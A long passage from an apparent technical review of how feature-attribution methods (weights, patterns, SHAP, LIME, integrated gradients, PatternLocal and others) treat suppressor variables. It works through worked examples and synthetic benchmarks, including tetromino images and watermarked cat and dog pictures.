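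Even suitable data may contain too few examples. With 100 examples, the estimated covariance between x2 and z will typically differ from its true value of zero by about 0.05. That is small compared with x1's covariance of 1, but a brain scan has thousands of measurement points, and some unrelated ones will have sizeable estimated covariances by chance. If there are more features than examples, the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse, so the analyst needs a penalty or another constraint to get a unique set of weights.

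Correlated signals cause a different difficulty. In the smallest case, x1 − x2 equals z exactly. Suppose we add a feature u that measures something else but has a correlation of 0.5 with z. If z and u both have a variance of 1, the pattern of the output is 1 for x1, 0 for x2 and 0.5 for u. If the analyst also extracts u as a second output, the general formula separates the two signals and gives u a value of 0 in the pattern for z. The formula can't separate out a signal that the analyst hasn't extracted. Haufe and colleagues add that data analysis cannot show whether two brain processes correlate because the brain works that way or because the experimenter presented two stimuli together. In either case, the pattern value for u reflects a real statistical dependence between u and z, whereas a weight on a suppressor may not reflect any dependence on z.

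Finally, the formula assumes a linear model. If a feature averages zero in both classes but varies more in one, its covariance with the target is zero, even though a non-linear model could use its magnitude to tell the classes apart. For non-linear models, Haufe and colleagues propose measuring how much the average output changes with a feature's value, which would detect this case. Gjølbye and colleagues compute a separate pattern around each input.

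### Reading weights and patterns together

Weights and patterns fail in different ways, so it makes sense to look at both. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues, 2015) works out which causal conclusions each combination of relevance in encoding and decoding supports. A feature is relevant in encoding if it is marginally associated with the experimental condition. It is relevant in decoding if it is associated with the condition given all the other features, so that removing it would make the best possible decoder worse.

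How to interpret an association between brain activity and an experimental condition depends on which came first. If the condition is a stimulus that the experimenter assigns at random, brain activity can't have caused it, so any association must mean that the stimulus affected the brain. If the condition is a response, such as moving the left or right hand, the activity comes first. An association may then mean that the activity caused the response, or that something unmeasured caused both.

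| Relevant in encoding | Relevant in decoding | Condition is a stimulus | Condition is a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Effect of the stimulus | Possibly a cause of the response |
| Yes | No | Indirect effect only | Not a direct cause |
| No | Yes | Not an effect, but provides context | Not a cause, but provides context |
| No | No | Neither | Neither |

A feature's relevance in decoding does not by itself support a causal conclusion about that feature. A suppressor is relevant in decoding even though it is not an effect of the stimulus. Conversely, if the stimulus affects one brain area, which in turn affects another, the second area responds to the stimulus but may add nothing to the decoding once the first is known. Feature x3 is like the second area, with a large pattern value and zero weight.

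Suppressors belong in the row for features that provide context. Other researchers had called such features confounds, but Weichwald and colleagues object that this makes them sound like contamination. They consider a suppressor informative because it must either influence one of the other features or share a cause with one. Grosse-Wentrup, Schölkopf and Hill had earlier used this kind of reasoning to conclude that fast gamma oscillations influence the brain's sensorimotor rhythm, assuming they had observed all the relevant causes.

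Weichwald and colleagues applied the rules to scalp recordings from 17 men who saw on-screen instructions to either rest or plan an arm movement. They measured the strength of one rhythm in six components of the recordings. All six varied with the instruction, but only two, from the sensorimotor and visual areas, were relevant in decoding. The other four responded to the instruction only indirectly, according to the rules, and none of the six was a suppressor.

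The evidence for those four components is weaker than the rules suggest, because it consists of failures to find an effect. The researchers treated a component as irrelevant if its p-value across subjects exceeded 0.10, and one of the four had a p-value of 0.126. Their decoder was also right only 53% to 84% of the time, depending on the subject, so it may have missed a small contribution. They acknowledge that more data or a more sensitive test could change the conclusions.

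Like Kim's reasoning about the pilots, the rules assume that causal effects never cancel exactly. In the factory example they do cancel, so the table would wrongly classify intelligence as context rather than as a cause of errors.

For linear models, an analyst can use the transformation of Haufe and colleagues to derive the encoding half of the table from an existing decoder. Weichwald and colleagues note that this use requires the variables to be jointlyGaussian, since otherwise zero covariance does not guarantee independence. They also note that in experiments on responses, a nonzero pattern value doesn't establish a cause. Forward (encoding) models are easier to interpret than backward (decoding) ones, but they give unambiguous causal answers only in experiments on stimuli.

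### The dispute over weight maps

Neuroscientists had been publishing maps of decoder weights for years, and they disagreed about how much of that work was in doubt. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, side with the sceptics and name two problems besides noise cancellation. First, the weights depend partly on the penalty or prior assumption the analyst chose. Second, when two voxels (the small cubes that make up a brain scan) are about equally informative, the fitting procedure may select one and drop the other.

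They trust a decoder's accuracy on new data more, since it shows that a brain region contains the information even if the weights don't show where. Researchers can map accuracy across the brain by training a separate decoder on each small neighbourhood, a technique called searchlight analysis. In the running example, a searchlight that covers only the suppressor, x2, would do no better than chance, and the map would peak where the searchlight covers both features.

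Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, partly defend weight maps. They object that Haufe and colleagues chose examples with weak signals. For a more realistic test, they took recordings from electrodes inside the skull of a resting epilepsy patient, kept the natural noise, and added an artificial signal to some of the 38 usable channels. They varied the signal's strength and the number of channels containing it, then trained two kinds of linear classifier.

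Channels without the signal received high weights when the signal was weak, but not when it was strong. In most settings, such channels seldom ranked in the top ten. Testing each channel separately, which sceptics often treat as the reference, also produced false positives, mainly when the signal was strong. The researchers concluded that weights can "in some cases" stand in for the underlying signal.

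Their results are reassuring about the rankings in this kind of recording, but they don't remove the theoretical problem. The ratio of the best weights in the running example depends only on the noise, so a strong signal must have helped for some other reason. One likely reason is that the classifiers relied heavily on penalties, because they had about 38,000 features and only 116 trials. A penalised classifier gains little from cancelling noise when the signal already separates the classes. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda also note that they did not vary the noise correlations between channels, which create suppressors, and that researchers can't easily tell whether their own data are among the safe cases.

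The transformation is now routine in some large studies of brain connectivity. *Shared and unique brain network features predict cognitive, personality, and mental health* justifies it with a version of the smallest case in which the noise is head movement in the scanner. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* gives a similar example and averages each connection's covariance with the predicted score over 40 splits of the data.

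## How attribution methods score a suppressor

Attribution methods work on any model, including deep networks that have no short list of weights to read. Wilming and colleagues worked out by hand the behavior of many of these methods on the two-feature model that the running example uses.

Wilming and colleagues conclude that most of the methods give the suppressor a nonzero score. These methods lack what Haufe and colleagues call the statistical association property, which a method has if it gives nonzero scores only to features associated with the target. Many users assume this property when they read the scores, whether or not every method should have it.

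Below, the model is f(x) = x1 − 1.6·x2, and the input to explain is x = (1.5, 0.5). The output is 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7, so the model predicts +1. The probability that z really is +1 is 98%.

### Scores that come from the function alone

The gradient measures how fast the output changes when one feature increases and the others stay fixed. In a linear model, each feature's gradient is its weight, so x1 scores 1 and x2 scores −1.6 at every input.

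In a deep network the gradient can be zero at an input even though the feature mattered, because the function has flattened out there. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, therefore proposed integrated gradients. The method starts from a baseline, a neutral input such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the actual input. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the distance each feature has moved. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so the score is

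wj·(xj − bj)

where b is the baseline. With the average input (0, 0) as the baseline, x1 scores 1.5 and x2 scores −0.8. These add up to 0.7, the difference between the model's output at the input and at the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that this always holds and call it completeness. Wilming and colleagues print a squared form of the expression, which would fail that check.

The suppressor's score depends on the baseline. If the baseline were (0, 0.5), x2 would score zero, but only because this input has the same x2 value as the baseline. Under Sundararajan and colleagues' sensitivity axiom, if an input and a baseline differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero score. The inputs (1.5, 0.5) and (1.5, 0) differ only in x2, and their outputs are 0.7 and 1.5, so any method that satisfies the axiom must give the suppressor a nonzero score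 for this pair.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) approximates the model near one input by generating many similar inputs, running the model on each, and fitting a linear model to the outputs, weighting the closest inputs most heavily. Here the function is already linear, so without a penalty the fit recovers its coefficients, 1 and −1.6. Generating more realistic inputs wouldn't help, because the same coefficients would fit the outputs perfectly even if the inputs came from the true joint distribution of x1 and x2.

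A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the input that would change the decision. For a linear model, the shortest route to the decision boundary runs along the weights, so the required change is

−f(x)·w / (w1² + w2²) = −0.7 × (1, −1.6) / 3.56 = (−0.20, +0.31)

The nearest point on the boundary is about (1.30, 0.81). In these units, most of the recommended change is to the suppressor.

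The diabetes example shows how such advice can go wrong. The patient with a glucose reading of 133 was about 99% likely to have diabetes after eating 30 grams of carbohydrate. With the same reading after 60 grams, the probability would be 47%, so a counterfactual explanation might include advice to eat more carbohydrate. Eating more wouldn't cure the diabetes. It wouldn't change the model's prediction either, because another 30 grams would raise the reading by 12, and the model subtracts exactly that amount. Haufe and colleagues make the same point about their own smallest example, where a real change in the suppressor also changes the other feature and leaves the output unchanged.

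### Scores that come from disturbing the data

A partial dependence plot shows the model's average output when an analyst sets one feature to a chosen value in every example and leaves the other features unchanged. Setting x2 to 0.5 gives an average output of −0.8, because x1 averages 0 over the whole dataset. The plots are straight lines, with a slope of −1.6 for x2 and 1 for x1.

Permutation importance measures how much worse the model gets when an analyst shuffles one feature's values among the examples. If the measure is squared error, the rise for each feature is

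2·wj·cov(xj, z) − 2·w1·w2·cov(x1, x2)

Rescaled to unit length, the weights are 0.53 and −0.85. The second term is 0.36 for both features, because shuffling either one breaks the match between their noises. The first term adds 1.06 to the score of x1 for its covariance with the target, bringing the total to 1.42. The first term is zero for the suppressor, so its whole score of 0.36 comes from the broken match.

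Shuffling x1 lowers the model's accuracy from 95.2% to 50%, and shuffling x2 lowers it to 78.3%. That 78.3% is worse than the 84.1% achievable from x1 alone, because the model now subtracts a different example's noise, which adds to the noise in x1 instead of cancelling it.

An analyst can also remove a feature by replacing it with a constant. Setting x2 to 0 lowers accuracy by 11.1 percentage points, to 84.1%, and setting x1 to 0 lowers it by 45.2 points. Retraining the model after each removal gives the same two figures here, because the best rule using x1 alone is to predict from its sign, and no rule using x2 alone beats chance.

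### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. To explain a prediction, an analyst adds the features one at a time, records how much each changes the expected output, and averages the changes over all possible orders. With two features, there are only two orders. The hard part is deciding what output to expect when some features are still unknown.

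Marginal SHAP, the simplest version of SHAP, fills in the unknown features with values from the rest of the data, as if the features were independent. When only x1 = 1.5 is known, the expected output is 1.5, and when only x2 = 0.5 is known, it is −0.8. The scores are 1.5 and −0.8, the same as for integrated gradients.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, warn that assuming independence can give very wrong explanations even for a linear model. They extended a popular approximation of Shapley values to dependent features. Conditional SHAP averages only over values of the unknown features that are likely given the known ones. For the example input, the expected outputs are:

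| Known features | Marginal SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x1 only | 1.5 | 1.12 |
| x2 only | −0.8 | 0 |
| Both | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The conditional value for x2 is zero because x1 averages 0.8 among examples with x2 = 0.5, and 0.8 − 1.6 × 0.5 = 0. The value for x1 is 1.12 because a high x1 probably includes some positive noise, so x2 tends to be positive too, with an average of 0.24.

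If x2 comes first in the order, the expected output doesn't change. If it comes second, the expected output falls from 1.12 to 0.7. Averaging the two changes gives x2 a score of −0.21, and x1 gets the remaining 0.91. Accounting for the correlation has shrunk the suppressor's score from −0.8 but hasn't brought it to zero.

Martin and Haufe trace the remaining score to collider bias, since knowing x1 makes x2 informative about z. They apply Shapley values to the expected target rather than to a model's output. In the diabetes example, knowing only the carbohydrate intake leaves the probability of diabetes unchanged at 15%. Knowing only a glucose reading of 133 raises it to 28%, and then learning that the patient ate 30 grams of carbohydrates raises it to 99%. The Shapley value for carbohydrates averages this last rise with the zero change from knowing carbohydrates alone, which gives about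 +35 percentage points. For a patient with the same reading who ate 110 grams, it is −14 points.

The proposed remedy, cc-Shapley, intervenes on the other features instead of observing them. If someone sets the glucose reading by hand, it no longer depends on breakfast or disease, so learning the carbohydrate intake afterwards gives no information about diabetes, and carbohydrates score zero. The method credits their usefulness in correcting the reading to the reading itself. But the analyst has to know the causal diagram, which observational data generally can't supply.

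Shapley values can also divide up a regression's R². In the running example, x2 explains none of the variance by itself but raises R² from 0.50 to 0.74 when added to x1. The suppressor gets half of that gain, 0.12, and x1 gets 0.62. Wilming and colleagues found a Shapley value of zero for a suppressor, but Martin and Haufe note that this result holds only for that example and for a specific approximation. With the true R², a suppressor that improves the regression always gets a positive share.

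### Methods that give the suppressor zero

A marginal plot is like a partial dependence plot, but it averages the output only over examples that actually have the chosen value. For x2 = 0.5, those examples have an average x1 of 0.8, so the average output is 0. The same cancellation happens at every other value of x2, so the plot is flat. For x1 = 1.5, the average output is 1.12, the value conditional SHAP uses when only x1 is known.

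Zien, Krämer and colleagues (2009), in *The Feature Importance Ranking Measure*, reduce this plot to a single number, FIRM, which is the standard deviation of the average output as the feature varies over the data. FIRM is 0.97 for x1 and 0 for x2. When data are scarce, they suggest fitting a straight line to the plot and using its slope instead. This amounts to dividing a feature's pattern value by the feature's standard deviation, which gives 1.36/1.41 = 0.96 for x1 and 0 for x2. They object to measures based on changing one feature alone because, in correlated data, a change in one feature usually comes with changes in others, which may strengthen or offset its effect on the output.

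The pattern, which has values of 1.36 for x1 and 0 for x2, also belongs in this comparison. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) build on it to explain deep networks in *Learning how to explain neural networks*. They argue that a method for explaining deep networks should at least work for a linear model, which is a very simple neural network, and point out that several such methods fail to explain one correctly. One of these is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network one layer at a time.

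Their alternative, PatternAttribution, multiplies each weight by the corresponding pattern value. Scaled so that its dot product with the weights is 1, the pattern is (1, 0). Multiplying it by the weights (1, −1.6) gives (1, 0), and multiplying that by the output gives scores of 0.7 and 0 for the example input. The scores still add up to the output, as they do for integrated gradients, but x1 now receives all of it. In a deep network, the method repeats this at each neuron, treating the neuron's inputs as features.

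Another old measure multiplies each standardised weight by the feature's correlation with the target. In a least-squares regression these products add up to R². Feature x1 gets 1.04 × 0.71 = 0.74, the whole of R², and the suppressor gets 0 because its correlation with the target is 0. The measure is harder to interpret when a suppressor also carries some of the target. If two features have correlations of 0.4 and 0.2 with the target and 0.6 with each other, the second feature's product is −0.01, and it isn't clear what a negative share of the explained variance would mean.

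The table collects the results. Scores that depend on the input are for x = (1.5, 0.5).

| Method | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, LIME, slope of partial dependence plot | 1 | −1.6 |
| Integrated gradients, marginal SHAP | 1.5 | −0.8 |
| Counterfactual (change needed) | −0.20 | +0.31 |
| Permutation importance (squared error, weights of length 1) | 1.42 | 0.36 |
| Feature removal (accuracy lost, in points) | 45.2 | 11.1 |
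| Conditional SHAP | 0.91 | −0.21 |
| Shapley regression (share of R²) | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| Marginal plot | 1.12 | 0 |
| FIRM | 0.97 | 0 |
| Pattern | 1.36 | 0 |
| PatternAttribution | 0.7 | 0 |
| Standardised weight × correlation with target | 0.74 | 0 |

### What separates the two groups

Suppose the same rule, x1 − 1.6·x2, runs on data in which the two features are independent, so subtracting x2 only adds noise. The gradient, integrated gradients, LIME, partial dependence, marginal SHAP and counterfactuals would all give the same scores as before, because none of them depends on which values of x1 and x2 occur together. They therefore can't show whether the model is cancelling noise. But the marginal plot for x2 would change from flat to a slope of −1.6.

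The methods that give a suppressor zero all use the joint distribution of the data, either of the features with each other or of the features with the target. Some methods that use it still give a suppressor a nonzero score. Permutation importance depends on the correlation between x1 and x2, and the suppressor's score would drop to zero if that correlation disappeared. But it measures how much worse the model performs when the correlation is broken, so a suppressor scores higher the more noise it cancels. Conditional SHAP uses the joint distribution throughout, but one of its two steps measures what x2 adds once x1 is known, which is where a suppressor contributes.

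The methods in the table that give the suppressor zero all depend on how a feature by itself relates to the output or the target, while the other features vary as they normally do. They therefore miss any information that exists only in combinations of features. Martin and Haufe illustrate this with a target that is the product of two independent features. If each feature is +1 or −1 with equal odds, neither is associated with the product, but together they determine it. A marginal plot of a perfect model would be flat for both. A feature with a flat plot and a large weight may therefore carry half of a combined signal rather than only cancel noise. cc-Shapley would credit both features of the product and still give zero to a suppressor independent of the target, but only because the analyst supplies the causal diagram.

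*The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues, 2026) tested a possible remedy, removing the correlation between features before training. It applied five transformations to the two-feature model. Most were forms of whitening, which makes all features uncorrelated with a variance of 1. After four of the five, the best linear rule still had a nonzero weight on the second feature.

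The exception was partial regression, which replaces each feature with the part that the other can't predict. In the running example the new features are

x1′ = x1 − 1.6·x2
x2′ = x2 − 0.2·x1

The first feature is the original model's output, so the best rule uses it alone and gives x2′ a weight of zero. However, the transformation has only moved the subtraction from the model into the data. Feature x2′ now contains −0.2·z, so it carries information about the target z despite its zero weight.

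Cholesky whitening adjusts each feature for the ones before it, so the result depends on their order. If x1 comes first, the weights are 0.96 and −0.66, but if x2 comes first, its weight is zero. Clark and colleagues conclude that whitening offers no fundamental protection against suppressors. They expect it to work reliably only when the data contain no more independent sources of signal and noise than there are features. In their image tests, partial regression was among the least effective transformations.

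### Why ranking the scores doesn't help

In the running example, raw weights fail to rank the feature that carries the target above the suppressor. Haufe and colleagues note that a suppressor's weight can be arbitrarily high compared with that of the informative feature. Rescaling both features to a standard deviation of 1 always puts x1 first in this two-feature model.

That reassurance disappears with a third feature. Let

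x4 = z + independent noise with a standard deviation of 2

By itself, x4 predicts the target with 69.1% accuracy. The best linear rule on all three features has rescaled weights of about 1.41 for x1, −0.8 for x2 and 0.2 for x4. In absolute value, the weight of the suppressor, x2, is four times that of x4, which carries the target, so any threshold low enough to keep x4 also keeps x2.

Removing features produces the same order. The model with all three features is right 95.9% of the time. Blanking x2 reduces this to 85.8%, while blanking x4 reduces it only to 95.2%. The ranking accurately reflects how much each feature helps the model, but x2 would come last in a ranking by information about the target.

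Scores for individual inputs are even less stable. Integrated gradients and marginal SHAP don't depend on the choice of units, because changing units alters the weight and the input in opposite directions. Yet in the original two-feature example, the suppressor's score is larger in absolute value than x1's for about 27% of inputs. In most of these cases, the noise in x1 offsets the signal and leaves x1 close to zero. An auditor checking one of these predictions would see the suppressor ranked first, even though it has nothing to do with the target.

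### Why faithfulness tests reward credit for suppressors

Researchers often don't know the correct explanation of a real model, so they test explanations by removing features. If an explanation is faithful, removing high-scoring features should hurt the model's performance more than removing low-scoring ones. In pixel flipping, for example, a researcher alters an image's pixels in order of their scores and records how quickly the model's output falls.

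Removing x2 really does hurt the model. Haufe and colleagues point out that methods which give the suppressor a high score will therefore look faithful. To see how the test chooses between explanations, take the earlier noisy copy of the model's output,

x3 = x1 − 1.6·x2 + fresh noise

The model does not use x3, although x3 predicts the target well above chance if the fresh noise is moderate. Integrated gradients gives x3 a score of zero and ranks it last, while the pattern ranks x2 last. Blanking each explanation's lowest-ranked feature leaves accuracy at 95.2% for integrated gradients but lowers it to 84.1% for the pattern. Integrated gradients therefore does better on this test, even though it gives credit to x2, which is independent of the target, and none to x3, which carries the target.

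For a linear model, the test and some of the scores are almost the same calculation. Setting x2 to 0 in the example input raises the output from 0.7 to 1.5, as x2's integrated-gradients score of −0.8 implies. PatternAttribution's score implies no change, so the method fails the test. Haufe and colleagues observe that removal is also central to Shapley values, so the scores and the tests used to check them have the same limitation.

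Sundararajan and colleagues distrusted such tests for another reason. Removing pixels can create unnatural images, and the output may fall just because they are unlike the network's training data. RemOve And Retrain (ROAR) deals with this by training a new model after each removal. It doesn't help with suppressors, since retraining without x2 gives the same 84.1% accuracy as blanking it.

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they couldn't find an empirical test that separated an explanation's faults from those of the model or the altered data. But their sensitivity axiom also requires a method to give x2 credit, so a method that satisfies it can't have the statistical association property in this example.

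The difficulty affects how researchers judge the alternatives. When Kindermans and colleagues removed patches from images in order of their scores, the linear form of the pattern did poorly. This may be because a linear pattern doesn't describe a non-linear network well, or because the test penalised the pattern for leaving out features that the network used to cancel noise. A removal test can't distinguish between these explanations, because it measures only how much the output changes.

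## What happens in trained non-linear models

Researchers who build their own dataset know which features carry the target, so they can check the scores against those features without removal tests. They have done this in several sets of experiments, first with linear models and later with neural networks trained on images.

### A linear benchmark with 64 pixels

In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) turned the layout of the simulated brain recordings described earlier into 8-by-8-pixel images. The suppressors are in the upper right corner, which contains the distractor but no signal.

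They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images for each of five signal strengths, trained logistic regression on 800 images from each dataset, and applied more than a dozen attribution methods. Their main measure was the chance that a randomly chosen pixel with signal gets a higher score than a randomly chosen pixel without it. That chance is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect ones.

LIME and two versions of permutation importance levelled off at about 0.6, even when the signal was strong enough for the classifiers to be almost always right. The pattern, FIRM, PatternAttribution and the closely related PatternNet came close to 1. LRP and a version of SHAP that accounts for correlated features fell in between. In one example, permutation importance and LRP gave the lower left corner, where the signal is free of the distractor, much less importance than the upper right corner, which has no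 signal.

In a harder version, the signal appeared only in the upper left, where the distractor always covered it. The classifiers then depended more on the upper right corner. A significantly smaller share of the pixels that the affected methods scored highest contained signal.

These rankings broadly agree with the hand calculations for two features. But the pattern's near-perfect result is less impressive than it looks, because the benchmark counts a pixel as important if it is associated with the class, and covariance detects every such association in these data. Wilming and colleagues also noticed that PatternNet and PatternAttribution produced nearly the same map for a single image as for the whole dataset. Those maps may therefore describe the training data more than the particular prediction.

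### Shapes on smooth backgrounds

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended the approach to problems that a linear model can't solve. Their images have 64 by 64 pixels and contain T-shaped or L-shaped tetrominoes, figures made of four square blocks. There are four tasks, with 40,000 images for each combination of task and background:

- Linear: one class has a T near the top left, and the other has an L near the bottom right.
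- Multiplicative: the shapes are in the same places, but they scale the background instead of adding to it.
- Rigid: a T or an L appears anywhere in the image, in any of four rotations.
- XOR: both shapes appear in every image, each either added to the background or subtracted from it, and the class depends on whether the two match.

The background is independent noise in each pixel, a smoothed version of that noise, or a photograph. Smoothing creates suppressors by blending each pixel with its neighbours, so that nearby pixels share noise. With the filter that Clark and colleagues used, two background pixels 10 pixels apart have a correlation of about 0.78, close to the 0.8 in the running example. A pixel just outside a tetromino carries no information about the class by itself, but it helps a model estimate the background underneath the tetromino and subtract it.

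The models' accuracy suggests they did this. With independent noise, the linear classifier was right 89.7% of the time when the shapes had a weight of 0.03 in the image. With smooth noise, it reached 100% even though the shapes were fainter, with a weight of 0.02.

Clark and colleagues trained a linear classifier, a fully connected network and a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. They tested sixteen attribution methods on images that the models had classified correctly. Their measures included the share of total importance that fell on the tetromino and the earth mover's distance, which reflects how much importance one would have to move, and how far, to put all of it on the tetromino.

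In most cases the scores were less accurate on smooth backgrounds than on independent noise. The drop was clearest in the rigid task, where the methods assigned more importance outside the shape. No method was best in every case, and models with similar accuracy could produce very different maps.

Suppressors may not explain the whole drop. The researchers adjusted the strength of the shapes separately for each background so that the models would reach at least 80% accuracy, and this usually made the shapes fainter on smooth backgrounds. In the multiplicative task, the shapes had a weight of 0.64 on independent noise and 0.04 on smooth noise. Only the XOR task used the same weight for both.

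PatternNet and PatternAttribution were less reliable here than on linear data. They did well on the linear task and best on XOR, where the shapes stay in place, but worse on the rigid task, where a shape can appear anywhere. A given pixel may then look much the same in both classes on average, so an average pattern reveals little about where the shape is in a particular image.

More worryingly, a Laplace filter, which is a simple edge detector, beat nearly all the attribution methods on smooth backgrounds in the rigid and XOR tasks, although it uses no information from the model. An attribution method could therefore do well on these images by highlighting edges, whatever the model had learned. Clark and colleagues advise caution about the rigid task in particular, because its shapes stand out much more than most real objects of interest.

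### Turning local weights into local patterns

Gjølbye and colleagues developed PatternLocal to extend the pattern to non-linear models. It explains one input at a time, in four steps:

1. Fit a linear model to the network's outputs around the input, as LIME does. For images, the features may be patches instead of single pixels.
2. Take real training examples and weight them by how close they are to the input.
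3. Run the linear model on those examples and compute the weighted covariance of each feature with its output.
4. Divide by the variance of the output plus a penalty, which keeps the result stable when there are few examples nearby.

LIME stops after the first step and reports the weights. It uses artificial inputs, whereas the third step of PatternLocal uses real data, in which the suppressor and the noisy feature still vary together.

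Gjølbye and colleagues illustrate this with three features:

p = s1 + d
q = s2 − d
r = d

The target is +1 if s1 and s2 have the same sign and −1 otherwise, and d is noise. The best rule is the sign of (p − r)(q + r), which equals s1·s2, so r is a suppressor. Near any input, the slopes of this product with respect to p, q and r are s2, s1 and s1 − s2. If s1 is 2 and s2 is 0.5, the local weights are 0.5, 2 and 1.5, so the suppressor ranks above p.

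The local linear model's output is then

0.5p + 2q + 1.5r = 0.5·s1 + 2·s2

The noise d has dropped out. If s1 and s2 have a variance of 1, the covariances with p, q and r are 0.5, 2 and 0, so PatternLocal assigns the suppressor zero importance.

Scoring features by their ordinary covariance with the target would give all three zero, because none of them is associated with the target by itself. *Null importance* (2026) reports that correlation also failed to identify the relevant features in three non-linear datasets. PatternLocal avoids this problem here because its local model replaces the product with a weighted sum.

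The exact zero depends on the size of the neighbourhood. The derivation uses covariances from the whole dataset, but weighting examples by closeness weakens the correlations among the features. Suppose d also has a variance of 1 and the weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 around the input. The covariances, before the division in the fourth step, become 0.375, 0.875 and 0.25, so the suppressor gets some credit again. As the neighbourhood shrinks further, the result approaches the original local weights. A wide neighbourhood avoids this problem, but it may include examples for which the network behaves differently.

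On the tetromino images, PatternLocal did clearly better than the other methods in the XOR and rigid tasks, except that edge detectors matched or beat it in the rigid task with smooth backgrounds. Gjølbye and colleagues also ran a cleaner test of suppression than the original benchmark's. In small XOR images, they kept the strength of the shapes fixed and gradually replaced independent noise with smooth noise. The other methods' maps became less accurate as the smooth noise increased, while PatternLocal's accuracy stayed about the same. This is the best evidence from these benchmarks that correlated noise makes attribution maps less accurate even when the signal does not get fainter.

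The evidence from brain scans is weaker. In *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification*, Oliveira, Clark and colleagues (2023) added artificial lesions to scans of about 1,000 healthy adults and trained networks to tell rounded lesions from irregular ones. Tissue outside a lesion may act as a suppressor by helping the network remove the background from the lesion area. But the benchmark has no version without correlations between that tissue and the background, so it can't show how much of a method's error is due to suppression.

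In a reduced version of these scans, PatternLocal had an earth mover's distance of 0.166 (lower is better), worse than integrated gradients at 0.101 and the Laplace filter at 0.131. When Gjølbye and colleagues counted only patches with a score above 0.9, PatternLocal had the best distance, 0.102, compared with 0.158 for the next best method. They consider this comparison more realistic because people usually look at the most important patches. Even with this cutoff, about 83% of PatternLocal's importance fell outside the lesions. The figure for integrated gradients was 54%, though it varied widely between images.

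PatternLocal also needs training examples that resemble the input, which may be unavailable for private data. The examples must also be spatially aligned, as brain scans are. The researchers chose PatternLocal's settings by comparing its maps with the correct answers on separate images. Each search for settings took 12 to 24 hours. They tuned other methods the same way, but PatternLocal had four adjustable settings, while LIME had one and several competitors had none. Someone explaining a real model has no correct answers to tune against, so PatternLocal may perform worse in practice.

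### Watermarks in cat and dog pictures

In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP on a model that recognised horses, and the map highlighted a photographer's watermark that was much more common in one class than in the other. Many people took this as proof that attribution maps can reveal what a model has learned, although nobody had checked whether the map would have highlighted the watermark anyway.

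*Feature salience* reports such a check, using 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs. The researchers put a light, translucent watermark in the upper part of some pictures and created three versions of the training data:

- Class-linked: 80% of dogs and 20% of cats have the watermark.
- Balanced: half of each class has it.
- Absent: no picture has it.

They trained 25 convolutional networks on each version. The balanced watermark carries no information about the class but may act as a suppressor.

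Test scores confirmed that the networks had learned different things. Each score is the chance that a network rates a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture. Networks trained on the class-linked version scored 0.92 on class-linked test pictures, but only 0.79 when the watermark was balanced. Networks trained on the balanced version scored about 0.89 on all three kinds of test data.

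Next, the researchers made two copies of every test picture, one with the watermark and one without, and applied five attribution methods. They ignored the sign of each score and divided the average score of the watermark's pixels by the average over the whole picture. A value of 2 means the watermark's pixels received twice the average importance. For pictures without the watermark, the same area scored between 1.0 and 1.2. The table gives the values for pictures with the watermark and the share of the variation explained by two factors.

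| Method | Trained on class-linked | Trained on balanced | Trained on absent | Explained by watermark in test picture | Explained by class-linked or balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 45% | 2% |
| Integrated gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 64% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 63% | 2% |
| LRP-ε | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 67% | 3% |
| LRP-αβ | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 54% | 3% |

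All five methods highlighted the watermark in every case, even for networks trained on images without one. The watermark's value was 1.7 with a Laplace filter and 1.4 with the brightness of the raw picture. So although the LRP map in the horse example correctly highlighted a watermark that mattered to the model, a similar map could have appeared if the watermark hadn't mattered.

The figures of 2% and 3% somewhat understate the effect of training because they include pictures without the watermark, where there is little for the training to affect. The published averages and standard errors imply that among watermarked pictures, the difference between class-linked and balanced training explains roughly 10% to 20% of the variation, depending on the method. Even at 20%, someone guessing from a single picture's score whether the watermark had been class-linked would be right only about 70% of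 the time.

The results also don't fit the idea that suppression explains the highlighting. If it did, the watermark should score higher in networks trained on the balanced version than in networks trained without it, since only networks trained with the watermark could have learned to subtract it. Instead, all five methods scored the watermark highest in the networks trained without it, perhaps because those networks had not learned to ignore it.

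Suppression may still have contributed, but if it did, other influences outweighed it. The researchers didn't show that the networks used the balanced watermark to cancel noise, and a network could reach the same accuracy by learning features that the watermark barely affects.

### The same pictures with inverted numbers

The watermark could receive high scores because it is bright or because it has sharp edges. To separate these explanations, the researchers reversed the usual encoding, in which 0 stands for the darkest value and 1 for the brightest. The picture stayed the same, but the watermark consisted of small numbers instead of large ones. New networks trained on these data were about as accurate as before.

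Adding the watermark now lowered the importance that Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε gave to that area, whichever version of the data the networks had trained on. Integrated gradients showed the same drop for networks trained on the class-linked and balanced versions, but no visible change for networks that had never seen the watermark. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the area more importance when the watermark was present, as an edge detector does.

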